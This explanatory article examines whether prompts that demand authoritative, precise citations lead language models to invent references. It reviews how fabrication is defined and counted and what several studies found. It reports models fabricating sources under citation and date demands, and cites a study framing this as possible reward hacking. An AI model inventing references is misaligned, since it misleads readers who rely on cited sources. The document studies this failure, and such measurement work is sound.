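# Do prompts that demand authoritative, precise citations make language models invent references?

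## What a fabricated reference is and how it is counted

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes cite journal articles, court cases or sections of statutes that do not exist. Such a citation usually looks right, with authors, a title, a year and a venue in the proper order, so a reader discovers the problem only by looking for the work. Many papers call this a hallucinated citation, though "fabricated reference" is plainer. In 2023 Walters and Wilder checked 636 references by hand and found that 55% of those from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 did not exist, as Naser (2026) recounts in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*.

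A tenant could ask a language model, "Can my landlord keep my deposit to cover ordinary wear and tear?" The tenant could also add "You are a leading authority on housing law" before the question and "Always cite the specific section" after it. Does the second prompt produce more invented references than the first, and by which method of counting?

The second prompt adds several things. "Always cite" is a citation demand, an instruction to supply references. "The specific section" makes it a precision demand, which also fixes the number, date range, format or exact location of what the model must cite. "You are a leading authority" is a persona prompt, which gives the model a role. The prompt does not explicitly allow abstention, which means declining to give a reference or saying that there is none to give, and the word "always" comes close to forbidding it. An experiment that compared only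 these two prompts could not show which part caused a difference in the results.

### How a model comes to write a reference

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. At "temperature 0", a common setting in experiments, the software always picks the most probable token. This process does not look up references in a catalogue. If a reference appeared many times in the training text, the most probable continuation is often the true one. If it appeared rarely or never, the process still produces text in the format of a reference, because the model has learned that format from many real ones.

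A language model first learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably do what a user asks. Ordinary chatbots have also been through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give the kind of answer people prefer. Developers usually train the model first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and often finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

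The measurements below come mostly from closed-book answers, in which the model uses only what it learned in training. It has no search tool or supplied documents from which to copy a reference.

### Where a wrong detail ends and a fabrication begins

A reference can be wrong in several ways, and the differences affect any count of fabricated references. The examples here are invented. Suppose that Harlow and Singh published an article, "Deposit Disputes in Private Renting", in the *Journal of Tenancy Studies* in 2014.

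- A model cites Harlow and Singh, "Wear, Tear and the Tenant's Deposit" (2016), and there is no such article. This is a fabricated reference. It identifies no existing work, even though both authors are real.
- The model cites the 2014 article but dates it 2015. This is a citation error, a wrong detail in a citation that still identifies a real work.
- The model gives every detail correctly, but cites the article for the claim that courts nearly always side with tenants, when the article only measures how long disputes last. This is an unsupportive citation.
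- The model cites a 1987 report by a regional housing association. No database covers such reports, and the checker can neither find this one nor show that it never existed. This is an unresolved citation. The word describes the state of the check, since the report itself either exists or does not.

For statutes, the cited item is the section. If an Act ends at section 12, a citation of its section 14 is a fabricated reference even though the Act is real. A citation of section 9 is unsupportive if that section exists but deals with gas safety and the claim is about something else.

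Studies disagree about the border between an error and a fabrication. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) sort citations into twelve codes. Six of these fall under "hallucinated", including the code for a wrong year on a real paper. A separate class covers cases that the evidence leaves open. *CiteAudit* (2026) formally defines a citation as hallucinated if no authoritative source matches all its essential fields, which include the year. Under either scheme, citing Harlow and Singh with the date 2015 counts as a hallucination.

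Naboulsi (2026) counts the same reference as real in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, an experiment on how prompts and post-training affect citations. Naboulsi calls a citation fabricated when no work matches it, or when its details point to a different real work, as when a real title carries the byline of another real paper. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of reference lists in computing education research, uses a stricter test. It counts an entry as fabricated only if repeated manual searches find no valid record and the entry contains verifiably false information. Because these studies define fabrication differently, their percentages can't be compared directly.

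Fabricated references can also be wholly or partly invented. Ansari coded 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and classed 66 as total inventions, 27 as partly corrupted, and four as real identifiers attached to the wrong work, according to the summary in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Chen Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026) describes references whose parts each look plausible but together match no real work. Some pair a respected journal's name with a title the journal never printed, and others combine real surnames from the field into an author list that no paper has. Some titles are near-paraphrases of real ones.

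### Checking a reference by program

Checking tens of thousands of references by hand is impractical, so most experiments use a program. Chen Zhao and colleagues asked four models 144 closed-book questions, with five versions of the prompt, and collected 17,443 citations. The models (Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-14B) are well behind the best of late 2026, but the checking method would be the same for any model.

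First the program parses each reference, that is, splits it into title, authors, venue, year and DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article. References that it cannot split go forward as unresolved. Next it looks for the work. If the model supplied a DOI, the program checks it in Crossref, the registry where publishers record DOIs. It also searches by title in Crossref and in Semantic Scholar, a large index of research papers, and keeps up to five candidates from each. Then it scores every candidate against the reference:

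$$s = 0.60\,t + 0.20\,a + 0.15\,y + 0.05\,v$$

Here *t* is the similarity of the two titles, *a* the overlap in authors' last names and *v* the similarity of the venue names, each ranging from 0 to 1. The year term *y* is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 if the years differ by one and 0 otherwise. A reference is labeled "existing" if its score is at least 0.85, "unresolved" if the score is at least 0.60 but below 0.85, and "fabricated" if the score is lower or there is no candidate.

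Suppose the closest candidate has a title similarity of 0.9, half the surnames in common, the same year and a venue similarity of 0.4. The score is 0.54 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.81, so the reference is unresolved. If all the surnames had matched, the score would have been 0.91 and the label would have been "existing".

An exact title is worth 0.60, so a reference whose title matches a record returned by the search cannot be classed as fabricated, however wrong its other details are. A reference to a real work can still be classed as fabricated if neither database contains the work, because the program finds no good match. If the databases do contain a real article, a reference with the right title and authors but a date three years off and an unrecognisable venue scores about 0.80 and is classed as unresolved. An invented article is also classed as unresolved if its title resembles a real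 one (0.75) and it shares the real article's year and half its authors. It scores 0.70, with 0.45 for the title, 0.15 for the year and 0.10 for the authors. The unresolved class therefore contains both inaccurate references to real works and invented references that closely resemble real ones.

The program does not check whether a work supports the claim beside it. Naboulsi planned a category for that failure, but the checking system never assigned it, so neither study counts real works cited for claims they don't support. The experiments also don't test citations to statute sections, which the tenant demands in the second prompt. Chen Zhao and colleagues check scholarly works, and Naboulsi's legal questions concern US federal case law.

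### How often the checks are wrong

To test their program, Chen Zhao and colleagues looked up 100 of the citations themselves in Google Scholar and in DBLP, a computer science bibliography. The program and the human checkers agreed on 75. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the disagreements were over citations the program had left unresolved. Of the 32 citations it labeled "existing", 31 did exist, and of the 33 it labeled "fabricated", 29 were fabricated. Of the 35 it left unresolved, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and the human checkers couldn't resolve the other 15 either.

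This matters because between 36% and 61% of all citations are unresolved, depending on the model and the prompt. With the simplest of the five prompts, 15.7% of Claude Sonnet's citations were fabricated and 46.2% were unresolved. If 16 in every 35 of those unresolved citations are fabrications, the true fabrication rate is about 37%. Chen Zhao and colleagues made this correction throughout and got fabrication rates from 33% to 75%, with the direction of every prompt effect unchanged. The correction assumes that the same share of unresolved citations is fabricated under every model and prompt, and 35 citations are too few to show that.

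Moving the cut-off has an effect of similar size. Naser collected 69,557 citations from ten models and scored them from 0 to 100 with a close variant of the formula above, using weights of 0.6 for the title, 0.2 for the authors and 0.2 for the year. The headline figures count every citation scoring below 80 as hallucinated, with no unresolved class, which gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a hallucination rate of 56.8%. With a cut-off of 65, the rate for the same citations is 22.8%. The ranking of the models also changes, with Kimi K2.5 dropping from sixth best to tenth.

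Most of the citations between the two cut-offs are probably real. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of them, and it confirmed 71. Yet Naser's headline figures include them as hallucinated, and they make up 58.3% of that group. Only 6.0% of the group bore no resemblance to any indexed work. The high percentages are therefore better read as the share of citations that a program could not confirm than as the share that models invented.

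Even with better cut-offs, a database lookup cannot distinguish a work that does not exist from one that the database does not hold. Naboulsi used five databases, including CourtListener, a collection of US court opinions, and compared the results with blind human labels on 50 citations. The results matched the labels for 46% of them. Naboulsi then added a language model as a "judge". It runs up to three web searches for each citation the databases could not confirm, then labels it real, fabricated or unverifiable. With this second stage, agreement with the human labels rose to 96%.

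That 96% makes the judge look better than it is, because a program that answered "real" for all 50 citations would have scored 88%. Naboulsi later drew 150 citations from the main experiment, deliberately including extra fabrications. On this sample, the two stages together matched the human labels 71.9% of the time, against 54.6% for always answering "real". Naboulsi says the 96% and the 71.9% are not comparable, because they come from different models' answers and the second check followed a stricter protocol. But the second sample is the better guide for judging the experiment's results.

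The judge erred mostly by calling real citations fabricated. When it overruled the databases and called a citation real, it was right 43 times out of 45, but only 48 of its 60 "fabricated" verdicts were correct. Database matches, which the judge did not initially review, were the least reliable, with only 12 of 20 sampled citations proving real. Naboulsi then sent 6,852 of these matched citations to the judge, which reclassified 1,836 as fabricated. The paper gives its main results with and without this correction.

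Naboulsi alone supplied every human label in the study, so nobody knows how far a second person would have agreed. The judge also changed during the run. It labeled 37% of the first 16,500 citations "fabricated" and about 49% of the rest, although the mix of citations stayed nearly the same. Most of Naboulsi's tests found no sign that this shift affected some prompts more than others, but one did for the prompt that permits abstention.

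Off-the-shelf tools show the same trade-off between missed fabrications and false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five of them on 104 hand-verified references, 71 sound and 33 problematic. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 problematic references. False alarms are a bigger problem when fabrications are rare. In a set of 1,000 references with ten fabrications, a tool with RefChecker's error rates would flag about 500 sound references along with the ten.

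People also wrote untraceable references long before chatbots. Zhenyue Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from papers written since 2020. Up to late 2022, a fairly steady share had no match, which they attribute to formatting faults and works outside the main databases. They count only the excess over that baseline as hallucination, without labelling individual references. The method suits a large body of published papers, but an editor can't use it to decide which reference to strike out. It also doesn't suit a prompt experiment, where every citation comes from a model and no earlier period provides a baseline.

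### Per citation or per answer

Even with a perfect checker, fabrication can be measured in more than one way. The per-citation rate is the share of all citations that are fabricated. The per-answer rate is the share of answers that contain at least one fabricated reference. A study can also report the average number of fabrications per answer.

Suppose each citation independently has a 20% chance of being fabricated. The probability that an answer with *n* citations contains at least one fabricated citation is then 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

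| Citations in the answer | Per-citation rate | Per-answer rate | Fabrications per answer, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 20% | 67% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 20% | 83% | 1.6 |

Asking for five references instead of one therefore more than triples the per-answer rate, even though each citation is no more likely to be fabricated. The per-answer rate can rise even when each citation becomes more reliable. For example, five references with a 15% chance each of being fabricated give a per-answer rate of 56%. Once almost every answer contains a fabrication, a further demand can add more fabrications while barely changing the per-answer rate.

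Independence is a simplifying assumption here. Fabrications may cluster, since a model that lacks one reference on an obscure topic probably lacks the others too. In the extreme case, where one answer in five has only invented citations and the rest have only real ones, the share of answers containing a fabrication stays at 20% however many citations each answer has. Chen Zhao and colleagues allow for clustering by grouping citations by question when they compute their margins of error.

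The more useful count depends on how the citations will be used. A lawyer who files a brief needs the per-answer rate, because one invented case is enough to cause trouble. Someone who collects titles for a reading list and looks each one up will care more about the per-citation rate.

Naboulsi counts an answer as fabricated if at least one of its citations is fabricated, and as clean if all its citations check out or it cites nothing. Answers that cite only unverifiable works are excluded. With the correction described above, 33.6% of all answers in the analysis contained a fabrication, compared with 56.3% of the answers that cited anything. A model can lower its rate on the first measure by not citing. The base version of OLMo-2-13B, an open model, cited something in only 5.3% of its answers, so its low fabrication rate is no evidence of accuracy. Naboulsi notes that a prompt that draws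 out more citations raises the first measure "mechanically".

Chen Zhao and colleagues measure fabrications per citation, a rate that does not rise just because a prompt asks for eight references instead of five. The two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same prompt and both be right. The tenant's two prompts may be even harder to compare. If the plain question produces no citations and the demanding one produces a single invented section every time, the per-answer rate goes from 0% to 100%, but the per-citation rate for the plain question is undefined because there are no citations to count.

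## What changes when a prompt asks for references

The simplest part of the tenant's second prompt is the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi tested the effect of such an instruction by asking twelve models the same 900 questions with and without a request for references, and later added three more models.

### The same questions with and without a request

The questions cover US federal case law, scientific literature and medical literature, 300 in each field. A third of each set is about well-known works, such as scientific papers with at least 1,000 citations. Another third is about real but obscure works, with between 2 and 49 citations. Naboulsi designed the rest so that no real work fits them, and the right response is to say so.

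The first twelve models come from three open-weight families, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Two are the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3, which builds on Meta's Llama 3.1, and the third is the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. Each family contributes four checkpoints, or saved versions: the base model and the model after each of three successive stages of post-training. Every checkpoint answered every question once under each prompt, at temperature 0 and with no other instructions.

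One of the four prompts permits abstention. The other three test the request for references:

- The neutral prompt is the question alone.
- The citation prompt adds a request for "at least two academic citations supporting your claim", in a standard format with authors, year, title, and venue or DOI.
- The length prompt adds a request for at least three substantive, detailed paragraphs and does not mention sources.

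The length prompt controls for answer length. Asking for citations may also make answers longer, and a longer answer has room for more references, real and invented. If length alone explained the citation prompt's effect, the length prompt would produce as many invented references.

The citation prompt requires a minimum number of citations in a precise format, so the experiment can't show what a bare "please cite your sources" would do.

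In the post-trained checkpoints, the per-answer rate rose from 34.2% with the neutral prompt to 73.7% with the citation prompt. The length prompt gave about 45%. These estimates come from a statistical model that allows for differences between questions and between checkpoints. The raw shares, in the same order, are 39.5%, 68.9% and 47.1%.

All of these figures are corrected for false database matches. Naboulsi registered an analysis plan before collecting any answers, and that plan counted such matches as real. Under that plan, the request raises the rate from 31.7% to 57.2%, and the length prompt again gives about 45%. The request adds 39.5 percentage points with the correction and 25.5 without it. Its rate is higher than the length prompt's by 28.4 points with the correction and 12.6 without it.

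The correction changes the citation prompt's figure most because answers to that prompt contained the most matches that needed rechecking. Many of those matches were false, so 57.2% is probably too low. The judge tends to raise false alarms, so 73.7% may be too high, and only one person labeled the data used to check the judge. The direction of the effect is much more certain than either number, and it stays the same when every unverifiable citation is counted as fabricated.

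The effect varies a good deal with the kind of question. The table gives the raw share of answers with a fabricated reference for all twelve checkpoints combined.

| Questions about | Question alone | Long answer requested | Two citations requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known works | 16.2% | 13.8% | 44.9% |
| Obscure works | 29.4% | 30.3% | 50.9% |
| Works that do not exist | 55.0% | 68.1% | 60.8% |

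Asking for references does the most harm on questions about famous works, where invention should be least necessary. This is probably because each of these questions has one obvious reference, which the models can often recall, but the prompt asks for at least two. The experiment did not test this explanation. The length prompt makes no such difference on these questions, which is good evidence that the request for references itself matters.

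The results were different for questions with no real source, where more than half of the answers contained a fabrication even without an added request. The length prompt raised that rate more than the citation prompt did. Base models lower the overall rate for the citation prompt, but the fitted model also estimates a slightly larger effect for the length prompt in post-trained checkpoints. When a question assumes a source that does not exist, inviting a long answer seems to be about as risky as demanding citations.

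The increase is also larger in law than in science or medicine. Across all twelve checkpoints, the share of legal answers with a fabricated citation rose from 17.9% to 53.7%, while the shares in the other two fields rose by about 10 points. Models gave more citations per answer in law (1.94, against 1.23 and 1.28 in the other two fields). The prompt asks for "academic" citations with authors and a venue even when the question is about court opinions, so it may lead models to add academic sources that the question did not need. The starting figure for law is low partly because many more legal citations could not be verified, and unverifiable citations do not count as fabricated.

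### Base models mostly stopped citing

The same request had the opposite effect on the first three base models, lowering their estimated rate from 9.0% to 0.8%. The raw rate fell from 7.4% to zero for OLMo 2, from 17.0% to 7.2% for the smaller Llama 3.1 and from 23.0% to 0.2% for the larger one.

This doesn't mean base models are more careful, because they mostly stopped giving citations when the prompt asked for them, and an answer without citations counts as clean. Naboulsi notes that base checkpoints often repeat the prompt, and a model that does this may never answer it.

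The three later additions were Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (a second post-trained version of the larger Llama) and the base and post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. With all fifteen checkpoints included, the post-trained result hardly changed, rising from 35.2% to 74.9% when the prompt asked for citations. The base result did change, because the Qwen base model rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, much as a post-trained model would. Naboulsi does not know why. Evidently, a model that its developer labels "base" may still follow instructions.

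That one model also shows which of the study's statistics to trust. The main registered test measures how much more the request raises fabrication in post-trained checkpoints than in base ones. In percentage points, the difference is 47.8 for twelve checkpoints and 41.5 for fifteen (33.5 and 28.9 without the correction). It can also be expressed as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 75% corresponds to odds of 3. With twelve checkpoints, the request multiplied the odds of a fabrication about 102 times as much in post-trained models as in base ones. With fifteen, this ratio is 6.75. The ratio of 102 depends on a few base models giving almost no citations, so it is of little use to someone who talks to an ordinary chatbot. The rise within post-trained models is more relevant, and it stayed about the same across the two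 sets of checkpoints.

### How neutral the neutral prompt was

Naboulsi treats any citation under the neutral prompt as unprompted, because that prompt adds nothing after the question. But the questions about well-known works ask for citations themselves. Across all twelve checkpoints, 67.7% of the neutral answers cited something, slightly more than the 66.6% under the citation prompt. Naboulsi has made only two sets of 50 questions public, to keep the rest out of future training data, so other researchers can't easily count how many of the 900 ask for citations.

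The experiment thus compares questions that often already call for a source with the same questions plus an explicit demand for two, so it does not measure the effect of adding a demand to a question that calls for no source. A chatbot can answer the tenant's plain question about the deposit, for example, with a paragraph of advice and no references. For questions like that, the starting rate could be much lower than 34%, and adding a demand could raise it by more than the experiment found.

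Naser tried to measure that starting point with ten commercial models and 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. When the prompts asked for papers, the share of citations that failed the check ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With the looser cut-off, the range was 9.3% to 23.8%. In what Naser calls the unprompted condition, none of the ten models' 3,030 answers contained a citation that the software could parse. Naser concludes that fabrication is "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic".

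The wording of the prompts undercuts this. The main text describes the unprompted condition as not requesting references, but the prompt printed in the appendix forbids them. Its system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the user's message, includes the words "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references", and the user's message repeats the ban. The result shows that ten models obey an instruction not to cite, but not what they do when a prompt neither requests nor forbids references.

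Naser also used a stricter parser for these answers than for the others. It counted a passage as a citation only if it had at least two of three features: an author and year, the name of a journal or conference, and a DOI or volume and page numbers. A made-up sentence such as "Alvarez (2019) showed this" would not count. The parser probably missed little because of the ban, but the same rule would overlook informal citations in answers to a truly neutral prompt.

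Even a fair control could not support the conclusion if it contained no citations. A model that gives no references scores zero for fabrication, however prone it is to inventing them. To learn whether models invent references without being asked for any, an experimenter needs to collect citations that models volunteer and count how many are false.

The word "induced" doesn't fit the figures for the prompted answers very well either. All ten models received the same prompts, yet their rates differ fivefold at the strict cut-off, so the model must matter as well as the request. The model-level rates probably also mix two tasks. In one, the model had to list at least eight papers from memory and cite only papers it was confident existed. In the other, it chose five papers from a supplied list. Across all models, the rate was 55% or more for papers cited from memory, depending on the wording,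 but about 42% for all citations together. Including the easier task in the totals would explain this gap, and would mean that the published rates understate how often these models failed the check when citing from memory.

Evidence closer to volunteered citation comes from mathematics. In *ResearchMath-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) asked eight open-weight models to solve research-level problems without internet access. Citation phrases appeared in 66.9% of their reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its final answer, compared with 10.0% on problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition. A more academic question seems to lead models to cite references, much as a request for them does.

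Many of those references were false. In a separate test, Son and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 label one Qwen model's answers to 500 problems, and Claude flagged apparently fabricated citations in 38% of them. Telling the Qwen model to attempt the problem itself and identify any unresolved steps cut this to 7%. So the rest of a prompt can also affect fabrication, by changing what kind of answer the model tries to write.

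### Current commercial models

Naboulsi planned to include closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, but the main experiment contains none. A pilot tested one, a version of Claude Haiku. Compared with the bare question, the citation prompt multiplied the odds of fabrication by 2.79 and the length prompt multiplied them by 6.25. Both prompts also increased fabrication in the main experiment, although there the citation prompt had the larger effect. One small model is weak evidence, though it is a reason not to assume that the citation prompt also has the larger effect in commercial chatbots. Naser tested commercial models, but most were small or mid-sized, and the study left out the largest ones.

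In two later studies, researchers asked stronger models for references without giving them a search tool. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it. Across five models released in 2026, 35.3% of the responses were fabricated. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of all 26, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests. When it answered, it fabricated 21.3% of the time. Only one other model declined more than 3% of its requests.

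These passages are a hard test because the missing reference in 50 of the 69 was itself a published fabrication, so there may not always have been a real paper to fill the gap. The prompts also demanded an identifier and full bibliographic details, and Topaz and colleagues warn that rates in ordinary use may differ.

Results were better on an easier task, in which the model could choose works it knew well. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, gave GPT-5.5 the title, abstract and other details of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each. At a low setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much computation the model uses before it answers, 78.3% of the references matched a real work and 12.4% had no acceptable match. At the high setting, the figures were 84.8% and 6.8%.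 The rest were possible matches. A missing match does not prove that the model invented the reference, but even at the high setting, a list of 20 contained more than one reference without an acceptable match on average.

A demand for references can also fail to produce any. The developers of *Paper Pilot*, a system for drafting scientific manuscripts, tested whether models would invent sources when every subtopic had to have at least one citation. *Paper Pilot* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini wrote confidently about all 60 of the subtopics planted as traps without citing anything. A count of fabricated references would give that model a perfect score on those subtopics, although its readers would know no more about where the claims came from than if it had invented sources.

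These three studies show how often current models fail when asked for references. None of them put the same questions to the models without that request, so they can't show how much it contributes to the failures. No published experiment appears to have repeated Naboulsi's comparison on the large commercial developers' current models.

### More references or less reliable ones

A demand for citations could raise the per-answer rate of invented references by increasing the number of references, by making each one more likely to be false, or both. In Naboulsi's experiment, the average across the twelve checkpoints rose from 0.87 citations per answer with the neutral prompt to 1.48 with the citation prompt. The share of answers that cited anything barely changed, so the average among answers with citations rose from about 1.3 to about 2.2.

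The extra citations could account for roughly two thirds of the rise in the share of citing answers that contain a fabrication, and lower reliability per citation for the rest. This is a rough calculation that assumes citations fail independently of each other. With the neutral prompt, about half of the answers that cited anything contained a fabrication, which implies a 41% chance of fabrication for each citation. At that rate, with 2.2 citations per answer, about 69% of citing answers would contain a fabrication. The actual share was about 78%, which implies a chance of about 50% per citation.

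The split is only a rough estimate because it pools base and post-trained models and uses average counts instead of their actual distribution. If fabrications cluster, the share due to lower reliability would be larger.

Naboulsi instead added the number of citations to the statistical model. With fifteen checkpoints, the odds ratio comparing post-trained with base models then falls from 6.75 to 2.28, or from 3.98 to 1.48 without the correction for false matches. But the demand itself affects the number of citations, so holding that number constant makes the comparison unfair, and 2.28 can't be read as the effect of the demand apart from quantity.

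Two answers with two citations each can differ in their risk of fabrication, because that risk depends partly on how much the language model has learned about the subject. A language model that cites two works unprompted has probably learned about several. One that cites two because the prompt required two may have learned about only one. The statistical model accounts for some questions being harder than others, but not for what each checkpoint has learned about each subject.

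Extra citations also raise the per-answer rate even if each citation is just as reliable. Naboulsi accepts both points and says that the adjusted figure does not separate the effect of quantity from that of reliability. The figure does suggest that quantity accounts for a good part of the gap between post-trained and base models.

The mathematics traces show that the number of references and their reliability can change independently. Son and colleagues compared an earlier and a later model from each of four model lines, with 90 traces per model, and had an AI agent check the references.

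| Earlier and later model | References per trace | Judged fake per trace | Share judged fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, V4-Pro | 4.9, 57.8 | 0.5, 11.6 | 10.2%, 20.1% |
| Kimi K2, K2.6 | 1.9, 60.0 | 0.1, 8.3 | 5.3%, 13.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5, 36.7 | 1.4, 7.7 | 21.5%, 21.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3, 32.7 | 4.5, 4.8 | 22.2%, 14.7% |

In all four model lines, the later model gave more references and more fake ones. The share of fakes rose in two lines, stayed level in one and fell in the other. These results compare models rather than prompts, but a demanding prompt could have the same effect. A reader who receives 33 references, 15% of them fake, has slightly more fakes to weed out than one who receives 20, 22% of them fake.

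A prompt can easily control how many references a model gives. Mobini and colleagues requested 40,000 references from GPT-5.5 and received 39,986; all 14 missing references were from one answer. But models can invent references even when a prompt asks for only one. When Topaz and colleagues requested one reference at a time, about a third of the responses from the 2026 models were fabricated.

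## What changes when the prompt fixes the number, date or form of references

The tenant who writes "Always cite the specific section" asks for an exact place in a source. Other users ask for ten papers, work published since 2020, or a DOI with every entry. Each of these demands rules out some references a model could otherwise give. Researchers have directly tested demands about dates and numbers, but have hardly tested demands for exact sections, pages or quotations.

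### One set of questions, five sets of instructions

Chen Zhao and colleagues put the same 144 questions to four models under five prompts. The questions come from six groups of academic fields, and many ask what evidence supports some claim. All five prompts ask for references with a title, authors, venue, year and DOI, and they differ as follows:

- The baseline prompt asks for one academic paragraph with exactly five references.
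- The date prompt adds a strict range of publication years. Every range ends in 2025, and the median range covers five years.
- The survey prompt asks for a summary of related work, sorted into three or four approaches, with eight references.
- The non-disclosure prompt tells the model not to claim access to memorised training documents, a rule that some commercial writing assistants might impose. It asks for five references.
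- The combined prompt contains all three of these changes and asks for eight references.

Each cell below gives the share of references that the checking program confirmed, then the share it labeled fabricated. The rest are unresolved.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.1-8B | Qwen 2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.1%, 15.7% | 23.5%, 28.1% | 6.8%, 36.9% | 9.0%, 44.2% |
| Date range | 11.9%, 34.7% | 1.9%, 45.1% | 1.1%, 39.4% | 1.4%, 45.5% |
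| Survey | 47.5%, 16.1% | 20.3%, 30.2% | 3.8%, 43.6% | 2.0%, 54.7% |
| Non-disclosure | 34.9%, 16.5% | 17.5%, 31.7% | 4.5%, 39.8% | 7.8%, 41.0% |
| Combined | 10.6%, 35.9% | 0.5%, 45.2% | 0.8%, 38.6% | 0.1%, 50.7% |

For Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o, adding a date range lowered the share of references that could be confirmed far more than any other single change. Yet at most 2.6% of the models' references were dated outside the range. Software that checked only the format and the years would have passed nearly all of them.

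A model could also satisfy the date range by changing the year of a real older article. The program would usually leave such an error unresolved, so changed dates can't explain why Claude Sonnet's fabricated share more than doubled. Gaps in the databases could explain some of the rise, if they hold fewer of the newest works.

The survey prompt asks for more references than the baseline and imposes a structure on the answer, but these extra demands did not consistently lead to more invention. Claude Sonnet's confirmed share rose by 9.4 percentage points (95% interval 2.8 to 16.2), and its fabricated share hardly changed. Qwen's confirmed share fell by 7 points, and its fabricated share reached 54.7%, the highest in the experiment. LLaMA also did slightly worse, while GPT-4o's change was too small to distinguish from chance.

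Chen Zhao and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet had enough real references in memory to fill a longer list. The task may also have become easier, because a survey of approaches can cite well-known general works, whereas a paragraph about the evidence for one claim needs works on that claim. The result for the combined prompt fits this explanation, because Claude Sonnet's gain from the survey form disappeared once the references also had to fall within the date range.

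Even for Claude Sonnet, the survey answers contained more fabricated references, about 1.3 per answer (16.1% of eight) compared with about 0.8 (15.7% of five). Confirmed references per answer also doubled, from 1.9 to 3.8. Whether the survey prompt is an improvement therefore depends on whether the reader will check each reference.

The non-disclosure prompt had small effects, and those on GPT-4o and LLaMA were barely distinguishable from chance. Models more often left out the DOI or wrote "n/a" in its place. This may make real references harder for the program to confirm, which could explain some of the decline.

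Every prompt in this experiment asked for references, so the results cannot show the effect of asking for them in the first place. Chen Zhao and colleagues also tried only one wording of each prompt. The four models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current model would do. The contrast between the date and survey prompts is more useful, because it shows that two demands can change the same model's results in opposite directions.

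### Recent works or a narrow range

Naser found that dates had a similar effect in ten commercial models. One prompt asked for "the most significant recent advances (2020–2025)" on a topic, and another for "the most important and influential papers". Of the references given for recent works, 74.1% failed the check, compared with 55.0% for influential works. All ten models did worse on recent works, by 12 percentage points (GPT-5-mini) to 24 (Llama 4 Scout).

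Both rates almost certainly cover only the papers that models cited from memory, which would explain why they are higher than the 42% for all of Naser's references. Each model answered 606 prompts from memory (101 topics, two wordings and three repeats) and, judging by the total number of responses, another 606 by picking papers from a supplied list. With eight references per answer from memory and five per answer from the list, about 62% of the references would come from memory. If 65% of those failed the check and all the picked papers passed, the overall rate would be 40%, close to the actual 42%.

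Naser's strict cut-off inflates both percentages. The difference between the two wordings is better evidence than either percentage alone, especially since it goes in the same direction in every model.

But the two wordings differ in more than their dates. The recent-works prompt sets a range of years and excludes most of the classics, while the other asks for the papers most likely to be mentioned in a model's training data. In Chen Zhao and colleagues' experiment, every range ends in 2025, and they chose recent years because models' recall is weakest for them. Neither experiment separates the effect of a narrow range from that of a recent one. A prompt asking for papers from 1995 to 2000 would be just as narrow but not recent, and no published experiment appears to have made that comparison.

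*GhostCite* (2026), a study of fabricated references in computer science, gives some indirect evidence that recency matters. Its test of 13 models varied the number of references and the use of search, but not the dates. Among references that the models dated to 2000, 27.6% were invalid, meaning no real title matched closely enough. The invalid share rose steadily with the stated year, to 98.8% for 2025.

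These figures are limited because the model also supplies the year of an invented reference. If models tend to give invented references recent dates, the share of references that are invented will rise with the year even if recency doesn't cause invention. A user who asked for older works might then get just as many invented references, with older dates.

### The number of references

The survey prompt changed both the number of references and the kind of answer. Yuefei Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, changed the number while keeping the topic and output format the same. They asked nine open-weight models for 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 computer science topics and collected 108,000 references. A program checked them first in OpenAlex, a large index of research works, and then with another model that could search the web. Two human experts agreed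 with 93% of the labels in a sample of 200.

All nine models gave a smaller share of references with correct titles when asked for 15 references than when asked for 5. This share is the nearest measure here of whether a work exists. For the instruction-trained version of Qwen3-30B, it fell from 55.2% at 5 references to 43.1% at 10 and 34.4% at 15. For Qwen2.5-32B, it fell much less, from 45.8% to 43.4% and then 40.2%.

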